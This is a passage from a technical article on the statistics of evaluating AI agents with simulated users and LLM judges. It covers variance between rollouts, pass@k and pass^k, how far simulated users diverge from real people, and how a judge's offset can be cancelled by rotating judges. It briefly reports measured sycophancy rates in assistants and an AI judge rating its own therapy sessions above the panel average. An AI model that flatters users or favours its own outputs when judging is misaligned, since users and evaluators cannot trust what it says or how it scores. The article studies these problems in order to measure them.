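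### Rollout and judge noise in simulated phone calls

In the ServiceNow benchmark, a language model plays a caller with a goal and a persona and speaks to a voice agent that can look up and change records. The 213 scenarios cover an airline (50), IT support (80) and human resources in healthcare (83). In one type of scenario, the caller wants to rebook a flight without paying more than a certain fare. The main results cover 12 voice agents, with five runs of every scenario.

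Bogavelli and colleagues used four of these agents for the variance analysis in their appendix and had the judge rate each rollout three times, which gives up to 3,195 ratings per agent for each measure. Two agents process speech directly. The other two are cascades, which convert speech to text, have a language model write a reply, and convert the reply back to speech. The table shows the lowest and highest share of variance among the four agents.

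| Measure | Scenario | Rollout | Judge's repeat noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 7.8–26.4% | 42.0–56.7% | 30.4–37.5% |
| Progress of the conversation | 4.0–20.9% | 54.4–59.1% | 23.2–36.8% |
| Faithfulness to instructions and records | 20.9–41.9% | 40.4–65.1% | 14.0–20.6% |
| Correct pronunciation of codes, names and amounts | 0.0–21.1% | 69.4–80.4% | 9.5–28.4% |
| Correct transcription of the caller (cascades only) | 19.7–26.1% | 68.4–72.0% | 5.5–8.2% |
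| Task completion (no judge) | 33.2–47.3% | 52.7–66.8% | – |
| Turn-taking (no judge) | 7.1–21.6% | 78.4–92.9% | – |

On the judge-rated measures, rollouts account for 40.4% to 80.4% of the variance, and variation between the judge's repeated ratings accounts for 5.5% to 37.5%. Rollouts are the largest source in every case except GPT-Realtime-1.5 on faithfulness, where scenarios account for 41.9% and rollouts for 40.4%. Judge noise can't affect task completion, because a program scores it by comparing the final database with the correct one, but more than half of the variance on that measure still comes from rollouts.

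The rollout share is high for pronunciation, but pronunciation scores vary little overall. On a scale from 0 to 1, their total standard deviation is only 0.05 to 0.10, compared with 0.31 to 0.40 for faithfulness scores.

Bogavelli and colleagues also found that, for each of the four agents and each of the four judge-rated measures that apply to all of them, the standard deviation was larger between rollouts than between readings of the same rollout. All 16 differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001). For example, the standard deviations for GPT-Realtime-1.5's progress scores in airline calls were 0.23 between rollouts and 0.07 between readings. The comparison slightly overstates the spread between rollouts, because an average of three readings still contains a third of the judge variance, but this is too little to explain a gap of that size.

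The rollout share, which the researchers interpret as real inconsistency in the voice agents, also includes differences in what the simulated caller says. They limited these differences by giving the caller a decision tree and by replacing the 12% of rollouts in which the caller or its speech went wrong. Mara and Deniz have no decision tree, so their rollouts could vary more. On the other hand, text conversations don't vary because of misheard booking codes or badly timed interruptions.

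The figures may therefore not carry over to other kinds of conversation, and *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports low rollout variance in simulated therapy sessions. The judge's share of the variance also covers only differences between repeated ratings by the same judge, not systematic differences between judges.

### The reliability of an average

The variance components show how much a researcher gains from more rollouts or more ratings. Let V_S, V_R and V_J be the variances due to scenarios, rollouts and the judge's repeat noise. If each scenario has n rollouts and the judge rates each rollout m times, the reliability of the scenario's average score is

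reliability = V_S / (V_S + V_R/n + V_J/(n·m))

Rating the same rollout more times reduces only the judge term, while adding rollouts reduces both the judge term and the rollout term, because each new rollout also gets a new rating.

Suppose scenarios account for 20% of the variance, rollouts for 60% and the judge for 20%. These shares are close to those for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live on progress of the conversation, which were 21%, 56% and 23%. One rating of one rollout then has a reliability of 0.20. Five ratings of one rollout have a reliability of

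0.20 / (0.20 + 0.60 + 0.20/5) = 0.24

while five rollouts rated once each have a reliability of

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.60/5 + 0.20/5) = 0.56

The last column of the table converts reliability into the chance that the scores put two randomly chosen scenarios in the right order, such as Mara with Deniz and Mara with another candidate. Guessing would give 50%. The conversion assumes that the true scores and the noise are normally distributed.

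| Rollouts per scenario | Ratings of each rollout | Reliability | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 65% |
| 1 | 5 | 0.24 | 66% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.56 | 77% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.61 | 79% |
| 16 | 1 | 0.80 | 85% |

Rating a single rollout an unlimited number of times would raise the reliability only to 0.25, because the result would be a precise score for one conversation that may be unusual for the scenario.

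With one rating per rollout, the formula simplifies to nR / (1 + (n − 1)R), where R is the reliability of a single run. For pass-or-fail results, kappa between repeated runs approximately equals R. The kappa of 0.46 for chats in *AgentPersonaBench* therefore implies a reliability of about 0.81 for an average over five runs. These chats need fewer repeats than the phone calls in the example because differences between tasks make up a larger share of the variance.

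### What a single run does not show

Suppose two assistants each pass 60% of simulated conversations. Assistant A always passes the same 60% of scenarios and always fails the rest, while Assistant B has a 60% chance of passing any scenario. If a researcher runs each scenario once, both score about 60%, even though B's result in any one scenario is close to a coin toss.

Two measures distinguish them. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k rollouts passes, and pass^k is the probability that all k pass. For a scenario with a chance p of passing,

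pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ  and  pass^k = pᵏ

Averaged over scenarios, assistant A scores 60% on both pass@5 and pass^5, while assistant B scores 99% on pass@5 and 8% on pass^5. A high pass@k is useful to a programmer who can rerun an agent until the tests pass. An airline needs a high pass^k, because a caller whose request fails isn't helped if another attempt would have worked.

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers estimate the measures from m rollouts, of which c passed. Bjarnason and colleagues use

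pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)  and  pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If three of five rollouts pass, there are ten possible pairs of rollouts. Nine contain at least one pass and three contain two passes, so pass@2 is 0.9 and pass^2 is 0.3.

In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) tested a coding agent based on the model GLM-5.1 on 16 tasks, once with a relaxed simulated user and once with a rude one, for a total of 32 test points. The researchers ran the agent five times on each test point and used automated checks to decide whether it had succeeded. It passed all five times on 15 test points and failed all five times on one. On the other 16, the result changed between runs. Yet the overall quality index, which combines these checks with five judge ratings, had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of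 100. The researchers deliberately chose a mid-range model to make variation visible, so a stronger agent might be more consistent.

The table compares this agent with two voice agents and with a coding agent that worked without a simulated user. Here pass@1 is the average share of rollouts that passed. For the voice agents, passing means completing the task, staying faithful to the instructions and pronouncing the important details correctly.

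| Study | Agent | Simulated conversation? | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogavelli and colleagues | Cascade with GPT-5.4 | Yes | 50.4% | 80.9% | 21.7% |
| Bogavelli and colleagues | GPT-Realtime-1.5 | Yes | 46.7% | 71.0% | 28.3% |
| Podivilov and colleagues | GLM-5.1 | Yes | 72.5% | 96.9% | 46.9% |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | DeepSWE-preview | No | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |

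The cascade with GPT-5.4 has a higher pass@1 than GPT-Realtime-1.5 but a lower pass^5. The confidence intervals overlap on both measures, so neither lead is certain. Across all 12 voice agents, the median gap between pass@5 and pass^5 was 44 percentage points for accuracy and 24 points for the caller's experience, which covers timing, brevity and progress.

The true gaps are probably larger, because Bogavelli and colleagues estimate pass^5 by raising each scenario's observed pass rate to the fifth power. If an agent passes four of five rollouts, this gives 0.8⁵, or 33%, even though one of the five failed. For a scenario with a true pass chance of 50%, the method gives 11% on average instead of the correct 3%. It would raise pass^5 for the GLM-5.1 results from 46.9% to 52.1%.

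### How many runs are enough?

The answer depends on the size of the difference a researcher wants to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues ran 12 combinations of model, agent software and temperature ten times each on 500 programming tasks. There was no simulated conversation and no judge, because automated tests checked each solution. The overall score had a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The usual formula for the number of runs each agent needs, which reproduces their figures, is

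n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · s² / d²

where s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the difference to detect. The constants correspond to a significance level of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With s at 1.5, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

Each run covers all 500 tasks, so 36 runs mean 18,000 attempts per agent. A smaller benchmark needs more runs. With 50 equally noisy tasks, s would be √10 times as large, and detecting a 2-point improvement would take 89 runs.

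Simulated conversations show similar variation between runs. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user press an assistant for agreement over five messages. When they reran the test on three assistants, the share of conversations with sycophantic replies changed by 3 to 5 percentage points over 390 scenarios, and the share in which the assistant handled the user's feelings badly changed by 4 to 11 points over 110 scenarios. The three assistants stayed in the same order. But in the main results, Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra had sycophancy rates of 26.2% and 27.4%, and a single run can't reliably rank two assistants that close together.

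Bogavelli and colleagues tested how few rollouts per scenario were enough by drawing smaller sets from their five. For the accuracy pass rate, 95% of the results fell within a range 8.5 points wide with one rollout per scenario and 3.4 points wide with three, so they used three in their later tests with accents and background noise. But this method treats the five-rollout average as exact, so the range shrinks to zero at five rollouts no matter how noisy the conversations are. Correcting for this gives a range of about 9.5 points for one rollout, 5.4 for three and 4 for five.

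Measuring an agent's consistency takes more repeats than measuring its average score. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) had AI agents answer research questions, usually 64 times each, with no simulated conversation. They calculated the intraclass correlation, which here is the share of variance that comes from differences between questions. On the hardest questions in one benchmark, the correlation was 0.30 for GPT-4o with web search and 0.63 for GPT-5 with web search. The estimates settled after 8 to 16 repeats for structured tasks but took at least 32 for complex reasoning. These counts are for estimating the correlation, and other evaluations may need fewer repeats.

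Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, do not recommend a fixed number. Their framework applies to any agent with pass-or-fail results, whether or not it talks to a simulated user. For M scenarios with N rollouts each, the variance of the average pass rate is

(τ² + average of p(1 − p) / N) / M

where p is a scenario's true chance of passing and τ² is the variance of p across the wider population of scenarios. Suppose an agent passes half the time on average, p has a standard deviation of 0.3, and the benchmark has 50 scenarios. The standard deviation of the average is then 7.1 percentage points with one rollout per scenario and 4.9 with five. Even with unlimited rollouts it is still 4.2, because the 50 scenarios are only a sample of the situations the agent could face. If the researcher wants to know only how the agent performs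 on those 50 scenarios, τ² drops out of the formula, and the standard deviation falls from 5.7 points with one rollout to 2.5 with five.

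## What does simulating more conversations not fix?

Simulating more conversations cannot remove a systematic error, such as simulated speakers behaving differently from real people. The average converges on the wrong value, and the shrinking error bar makes that value look more certain.

Suppose that simulated meetings between Mara and Deniz get an average rating of 6, with the variance of 2.5 from the earlier table. Also suppose that real people like them would get an average of 5 from the same judge, because they are less polite about the trumpet. The table below shows what happens as a researcher adds rollouts.

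| Rollouts | Typical 95% interval | Chance that the interval contains 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.6 to 7.4 | 71% |
| 20 | 5.3 to 6.7 | 19% |
| 100 | 5.7 to 6.3 | under 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 to 6.1 | practically zero |

The average of n rollouts has an expected squared error of 1 + 2.5/n, where 1 is the square of the one-point bias and 2.5/n is the rollout noise. With three or more rollouts, the bias adds more to the error than the noise does. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) gives a similar example with simulated answers to a yes-or-no survey question. With 18 or more simulated answers, the confidence interval became too narrow to include the true human average.

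### The same agent with different users

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of error on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI customer-service agent looks up and changes orders. As in the phone-call benchmark, a program checks whether the agent succeeded, mainly from the final database. The researchers used GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. Over 115 retail tasks, the agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

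The largest gap, 8.9 points, is about three times its standard error, so rollout noise alone probably doesn't explain it. But it is the largest of six possible gaps, and each success rate comes from only three runs.

The researchers then had people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer. They chose 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty, from tasks the agent had failed in all five simulated runs to tasks it had always completed. At each level, they compared the agent's success rate with simulated users to its success rate with people. The average gap, called the calibration error, was 15.1 points for US participants. The overall success rates were only about 5 points apart (50% in simulation and 45.2% with people) because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On the hardest tasks, the agent succeeded 0% of the time in simulation and 30.8% with people,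 while on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

Even a perfect simulator would have some calibration error in this test, because an agent can fail a task five times in a row through bad luck. If the true chances of success were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, tasks with five straight failures would have an average success chance of 14%, and the expected calibration error would be about 9 points. The calibration error of 15.1 points therefore overstates the simulator's own error.

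The differences between groups are harder to explain this way, because the researchers compared every group with the same simulated results. The table shows participants aged 18 to 34.

| Group | Calibration error | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

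Across all ages, the calibration error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The study recruited only White participants for one group and only Black participants for the other, so it can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

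Simulated conversations also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures and 24% of the failures with people. The user was most often the cause of failures with people. A developer who studies only simulated failures could spend too much time on the agent's mistakes and too little on helping users who misunderstand the agent or leave out information.

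### The User-Sim Index

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 retail and airline tasks, three people per task, and had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people.

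The simulated customers made the agent's work easier. GPT-4o, playing the customer, was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1.0% of its turns had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% for people. In one task, a person returning an air purifier gave a few words at a time and needed eight turns, while GPT-4o wrote complete sentences and finished in three.

The User-Sim Index combines six scores from 0 to 100:

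USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 · (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

D1 to D4 compare communication style, the amount of information the customer gives, clarification and reactions to errors. Each is an average over several measures, such as the share of polite turns. If a measure is M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

100 · 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o gets 100 · 2 · 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) = 48 for politeness and 7 for short turns. ECE is a calibration error like the one above, expressed as a fraction. Here the researchers define a task's difficulty by the agent's average success over all simulators, so bad luck in a few runs matters less. Eval measures how closely the model's ratings of conversations match people's.

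The best simulator was DeepSeek-V3.1. The column for people shows how closely separate groups of participants matched one another.

| Component | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style (D1) | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information (D2) | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification (D3) | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to errors (D4) | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Task outcomes, 100 · (1 − ECE) | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings (Eval) | 97.4 | 74.3 |
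| USI | 92.7 | 76.0 |

The index has two weaknesses. It compares averages over all customers, so if half of real customers are always polite and half never are, a simulator whose customers are all polite half the time gets a perfect politeness score. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) warns that similarity between populations can hide this kind of failure to match individual users. The formula also lowers the score too much for small differences in rare behaviour. If people use emotional words in 1.3% of turns and a simulator uses them in 0.7%, the score for that measure is only 70.

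More capable models were not always more faithful. The index rose from GPT-3.5-turbo (62.1) through GPT-4o (71.2) to GPT-5.1 (73.5), but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 66.0. The newest models in the comparison date from early 2026, so later ones may do better.

### Simulators as raters

After each conversation, participants answered a survey about the agent, and language models answered the same questions about the same conversations. GPT-5.1, the model Zhou and colleagues examined most closely, rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than participants did on a scale from 1 to 3, and the wish to use the agent again 0.83 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5. It rated task success slightly lower than they did. A study that uses one model to play the customer and to rate the service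 can therefore make two errors in the agent's favour, because the model is easier to serve than a real customer and rates the service more favourably.

People also disagreed with the benchmark's automatic check, and considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations it had marked as failures. The check may still be right in these cases, because a customer can leave satisfied without knowing that the agent changed the wrong order, but it doesn't measure the customer's experience.

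### Checking rollouts and rerunning bad ones

One remedy is to discard conversations in which the simulated user made a mistake. In the phone-call benchmark, Bogavelli and colleagues had a judge check every call before scoring it, and they replaced the 12% that failed. In 64% of the calls with faulty behaviour, the caller hung up too early, for instance in the same turn that it gave the agent information to act on. In 53% it departed from its decision tree, and in 29% it left out necessary information. Many calls had more than one fault.

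*ARGUS* (2026), which proposes a stricter way to simulate customers, found that with existing simulators, 48% to 61% of the agent's successes came from conversations in which the simulated user had broken its rules. Typically, the user revealed key information too early or accepted any compromise when the agent struggled. The paper's own method lowered the share to 34%. The agent might still have succeeded in some of these conversations if the user had followed the rules. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025), a benchmark for agents that search patient records, reports that automatically correcting one mistake by the simulated user can introduce another.

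These checks test whether the simulated user followed its script, not whether it behaved like a person. Seven reviewers also listened to 50 of Bogavelli and colleagues' simulated airline calls and judged all of them realistic. But patient, well-organised callers are realistic too, so the review would not reveal whether there were too many of them.

Rerunning discarded conversations can also bias the results if the agent's behavior affects which ones are discarded. Suppose agent A confuses 20 of 100 callers so badly that they hang up, and succeeds with 60 of the other 80. Agent B confuses nobody and succeeds with 70 of 100, so B is better, by 70% to 60%. If the researcher treats the hang-ups as simulator errors and reruns those calls until the caller stays on the line, A's expected score rises to 60/80, or 75%, and A wrongly appears better than B.

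Bogavelli and colleagues reduce this risk by defining the caller's errors narrowly, but a confusing agent might still cause more of them. Researchers can report how many calls they discarded for each agent and work out the worst case. If they discard 12% of first attempts and the agent succeeds in half of the rest, its success rate over all first attempts is between 44% and 56%.

Human data can have the same problem. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to remove conversations in which participants had played their role badly. In a test on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If it mostly rejects unusual participants, the remaining ones will look more alike than real customers do.

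*Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi et al., 2026) analyses a related mistake in training simulators. Developers often label each recorded conversation with its outcome, such as "the user bought something", and train the simulator to act out a given label. In the paper's example, an old agent recommends a good product and a bad one equally often. Customers buy the good one 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, so half of all conversations end in a purchase. A simulator that draws its labels from these records will buy half the time whatever the agent does. If a new agent always recommends the good product, its real success rate is 80%, but the simulation still shows 50%.

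Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend describing the simulated user only by traits that are fixed before the conversation, such as low patience, or updating the user's state at each turn from what has happened so far. In a collection of real chats, people took 4.3 turns on average. A simulator trained on summaries of whole conversations took 7.4, and one with turn-by-turn states took 4.8. But people refined their requests step by step in 48% of chats, while the two simulators did so in only 29% and 30%.

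### Prompting, training and steering

Researchers can also change the simulator itself, most easily by improving its prompt. In a small test on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. Its share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

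When Seshadri and colleagues prompted the simulated user with a typical first name and a city from the participants' country, the calibration error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants but rose by 8.6 points for Kenyan ones. Some of this change may be random variation between runs, because five new runs with the old prompt would also move some tasks to another difficulty level.

Training on human conversations is more thorough, but it has not solved the problem either. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, the four models specially trained to imitate users or sound human scored between 46.9 and 67.2. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* compared simulated meetings and debates with real ones. A judge gave the real conversations 5.2 out of 10 for consistency and 5.7 for collaboration. Conversations written by GPT-4.1 with an ordinary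 prompt scored over 8 on both, because the speakers rarely misunderstood or interrupted each other. After GPT-4.1 was trained on real conversations, those it wrote one turn at a time scored 5.3 and 5.7, almost the same as the real ones.

Counting individual behaviours showed that the match was misleading. In the trained model's conversations, speakers repeated themselves far more than people do, answering one another with "Exactly", "That's right" and "Okay". Two kinds of conversation can get the same overall score even when their faults are different.

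Jeong and colleagues tried to steer a model away from its habits as an assistant. They had it reflect on 720 real chats, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's, and calculated the average difference between its activations in the two cases. Adding this difference to the activations while the model played a user made its messages shorter and more casual. In the maths-tutoring simulations, it also changed how often the simulated students showed signs of struggling.

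| Share of student messages with | Real students | No steering | Strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 34% | 39% | 57% |
| Misunderstanding | 22% | 4% | 19% |
| Mistakes | 10% | 13% | 25% |
| Questions | 37% | 75% | 73% |

Steering brought misunderstandings close to the real level but exaggerated doubt and mistakes. It also made the simulated students less like the particular people they were supposed to imitate. In another test, the steered model predicted more often that a user would give up on a conversation, but it rarely predicted the right moment.

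A detailed profile of the student's writing and learning style, with instructions about message length, raised similarity from 2.6 to 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, much more than steering did. But the prompt revealed how long the real student's messages were, which a developer wouldn't know about a future user.

### Several simulators can share an error

Averaging over several user models reduces the errors peculiar to each one, but not the errors they share. If three simulators overstate an agent's success by 8, 10 and 12 points, their average is still 10 points too high, and their close agreement could make the result look reliable. *Wrong Together* (2026) makes this point about simulated surveys, and adds that comparing groups can cancel part of a shared error. As with a strict judge, an error that is the same for every agent leaves the ranking intact, but simulated customers may give more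 help to some agents, such as those that rarely ask for missing information.

Using several simulators is still worthwhile, because a large disagreement between them shows that the result depends on the user model. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and both easy and hard cases. Researchers should report whether the ranking stays the same and look at which conversations fail and why, because matching the overall success rate is not enough. In *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), a simulator without information about individual users came closest to the human success rate when Llama played the user, but a method that used such information better reproduced the kinds of failure real users had met.

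## How should a fixed budget be divided among scenarios, rollouts and judges?

The best division depends on what the ratings are for. To estimate an assistant's average score, researchers should use many scenarios and several judges. To rank individual scenarios, such as Mara paired with Deniz against Mara paired with another candidate, they need many rollouts of each. Simulating more conversations does not remove the offset of a single judge or the errors of a single user model.

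### Generalizability theory

Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser introduced generalizability theory in 1963 to work out how much a test score depends on the circumstances of the test. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), which applies the theory to human and AI raters of a Chinese exam, contrasts it with classical test theory, which puts all error into a single term. Generalizability theory splits the error by source, such as the questions, the marker and the day. Each source is called a facet. Researchers run one study that varies the facets, estimate a variance component for each, and use the components to predict how reliable other designs would be. The earlier comparison of five readings of one rollout with five separate rollouts was a prediction of this kind.

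A study can measure the effect of a facet, such as the judge, only if it varies that facet. If one judge rates everything, every score contains the same offset, which can't be detected from the data. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how a reliability figure can seem to describe the judge when it mostly describes the material. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against ten-point checklists. A standard coefficient for how consistently the checklist points rank the answers was 0.52 for Haiku's verdicts and also 0.52 for the correct verdicts, which contain no judging errors. In simulations where the judge always got 4.7% of verdicts wrong, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the answers differed in quality.

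### Why more conversations don't remove a judge's offset

*CyclicJudge* applies the theory to language models as judges. It treats each score as a sum of five parts: the assistant's average score, an effect of the scenario, an effect of the rollout, the judge's offset, and a residual for everything else. Suppose a study has S scenarios with n rollouts each, and k judges, drawn at random from a panel of K, rate every rollout. The variance of the assistant's average score is then

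V_S/S + V_R/(S·n) + V_E/(S·n·k) + (V_O/k) · (K − k)/(K − 1)

- V_S is the variance between scenarios. Only more scenarios reduce this term.
- V_R is the variance between rollouts of the same scenario. More scenarios and more rollouts both reduce it.
- V_E is the residual variance. It includes the judge's repeat noise and any special liking a judge has for a particular scenario or conversation.
- V_O is the variance of the judges' offsets. Its term contains neither S nor n, so more conversations have no effect on it.

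The last fraction equals 1 for a single judge and 0 when the whole panel takes part, because the judges' offsets from the panel's mean add up to zero.

*CyclicJudge* tests this on MindEval, a benchmark of simulated therapy sessions that Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025) developed with clinical psychologists. An AI therapist talks to a simulated patient for ten turns, and a judge scores the session on qualities such as empathy and safety. The paper uses 50 patients, five rollouts per patient and five judges, and describes the scores as running from 1 to 5. Each of the five judges also served as the therapist. The table shows the judges' average scores for two of the therapists.

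| Judge | GPT-5.2 as therapist | Offset for GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as therapist | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.04 | +0.11 | 3.86 | −0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.51 | +0.58 | 4.67 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.76 | −0.17 | 4.05 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.95 | +0.02 | 4.72 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.39 | −0.54 | 4.84 | 1.45 |
| Panel mean | 3.93 | 0 | 4.43 | 0.50 |

For GPT-5.2, the variance components are 0.021 for scenarios, 0.047 for rollouts, 0.132 for judge offsets and 0.207 for the residual. With 50 scenarios, one rollout each and one judge, the variance of the average score is

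0.021/50 + 0.047/50 + 0.207/50 + 0.132 = 0.0055 + 0.132 = 0.1375

The judge's offset makes up 96% of this total. Running five rollouts per scenario with the same judge lowers it only to 0.1334, because the part it reduces was already small. Using two judges instead of one cuts the offset term to 0.132/2 × 3/4, or 0.05.

Repeating the study with the same judge would not reveal the problem. Llama's average would typically move by about 0.07 points between repetitions but stay more than half a point above the panel's every time.

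### Three ways to assign the judges

Suppose a researcher has a budget of five judge readings per scenario. All five judges can read the same rollout, each of five rollouts can go to a randomly chosen judge, or each of the five judges can read a different rollout. *CyclicJudge* recommends the third design, which it also calls CyclicJudge. The table gives the variance for each design with GPT-5.2 as the therapist.

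| Design for 50 scenarios | Rollouts | Readings | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rollout each, one judge throughout | 50 | 50 | 0.1375 | 0.371 |
| One rollout each, judges take turns across scenarios | 50 | 50 | 0.0055 | 0.074 |
| Five rollouts each, one judge throughout | 250 | 250 | 0.1334 | 0.365 |
| One rollout each, all five judges read it | 50 | 250 | 0.0022 | 0.047 |
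| Five rollouts each, random judge for each | 250 | 250 | 0.0020 | 0.044 |
| Five rollouts each, judges take turns | 250 | 250 | 0.0014 | 0.038 |

Having the judges take turns avoids the extra variance that comes from assigning them at random or having them all read the same rollout. Random assignment can give the strictest judge three of the five rollouts by chance, which adds V_O/250 to the variance. Having all five judges read the same rollout prevents this, but it leaves only one conversation per scenario, which adds 4·V_R/250.

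The second row is the most useful for a small study. It needs no more conversations or readings than the first, yet its variance is 25 times smaller. The researcher only has to shuffle the scenarios before assigning them to the judges in turn. Without shuffling, if every fifth patient in the list were suicidal, one judge would get all of those sessions.

The paper also checked how often each design ranked the wrong model first out of five, counting the full panel's choice as right. On MT-Bench, with five readings per question, this happened in 51% of resampled studies with a single judge, 33% with random judges, 27% with all judges on one answer and 20% with judges taking turns. With 50 readings per question, the error rate fell to 0.2% with judges taking turns but stayed near 50% with a single judge. On the therapy sessions, a single judge was wrong 20% of the time, and the three multi-judge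 designs were never wrong. Four of the five judges there ranked the therapists in the same order, although the table shows that they disagreed widely about the size of Claude's lead.

These comparisons count only the cost of the judges' readings. That suits MT-Bench, where a model answers two fixed questions, but a simulated therapy session takes many model calls to generate. With the GPT-5.2 figures, once a rollout costs more than about 1.1 times as much as a reading, it is better to have all five judges read every rollout than to have them take turns, with one judge per rollout. If a session costs as much as ten readings, five sessions with one reading each cost the equivalent of 55 readings per scenario and give a variance of 0.0014, while three sessions with five readings each cost the equivalent of 45 and give 0.0010. Taking turns is still the right choice when the budget allows only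 one reading per rollout.

For estimating an overall average, adding scenarios reduces the variance more than adding rollouts of the same scenarios. With one session for each of 250 patients, the variance would be 0.0011 instead of 0.0014. The gain is small because GPT-5.2 does about equally well with all patients. On MT-Bench, where its scores vary much more between questions, 400 questions answered once would give a variance of 0.0032, against 0.0095 for 80 questions answered five times. Measuring the assistant's consistency still requires repeated rollouts.

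### What the rotation cancels

The 0.0014 measures the distance from the average of these five judges. *CyclicJudge* says that this average is not the truth, and that any bias all five share stays in the score. The panel is also a somewhat arbitrary reference, since it gives Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, the same weight as Claude Sonnet 4.6. Qwen's average scores for the five therapists differ by less than 0.8 points, while Gemini's differ by 3.

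Rotation removes the chance variation from drawing one judge from the panel, but the result still depends on which five judges make up the panel. If we treat them as a random sample from a large population of possible judges, the best estimate of V_O rises from 0.132 to 0.132 × 5/4 = 0.165, and a five-judge average still has an offset variance of 0.165/5 = 0.033. That is more than 20 times the 0.0014 and corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.18 points.

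The formula also assumes that each judge adds one fixed offset to every score it gives a particular assistant. If a judge is lenient with cheerful patients and strict with angry ones, its average offset cancels but these differences remain in the residual. A judge's offset can also differ between therapists, in which case it doesn't cancel when they are compared. Claude scored its own sessions 0.41 points above the panel's average and every other therapist's below it. An offset measured on one task may not apply to another. Gemini was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench and one of the strictest on the therapy sessions.

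An offset can change within a week. In *Better Deck or Different Judge?* (Gibert, Despujols and Rochet, 2026), several judges scored 17 AI-written banking presentations on a 100-point scale. In one round, Claude Sonnet scored the presentations 11.8 points higher than Claude Opus. Five days later, Sonnet scored the same files 1.2 points lower than Opus had. The cause is unknown, but the settings, the tools or the model version behind the name could have changed. The offset also varied between sessions. When Opus scored one set of presentations twice, its average rose by 2.0 points, mostly because of one session, where scores rose by 5.6.

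If judges take turns but each runs on a different day, a change of this kind can look like a difference between scenarios. Running all the judges over the same period and mixing the scenarios within each batch reduces this risk.

The same study shows how much the purpose of a rating matters. In the final round, the choice of judge accounted for 59% of the variance between scores, the presentation for 14%, and interactions and noise for 27%. Averaging five judges gives a reliability for ranking the presentations of

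14 / (14 + 27/5) = 0.72

while the reliability of the scores as absolute levels is

14 / (14 + 59/5 + 27/5) = 0.45

These are the consistency and absolute agreement defined earlier, so five judges may be enough to rank the presentations but too few to apply a pass mark. The percentages come from presentations and may differ for transcripts of conversations.

### Ranking individual scenarios

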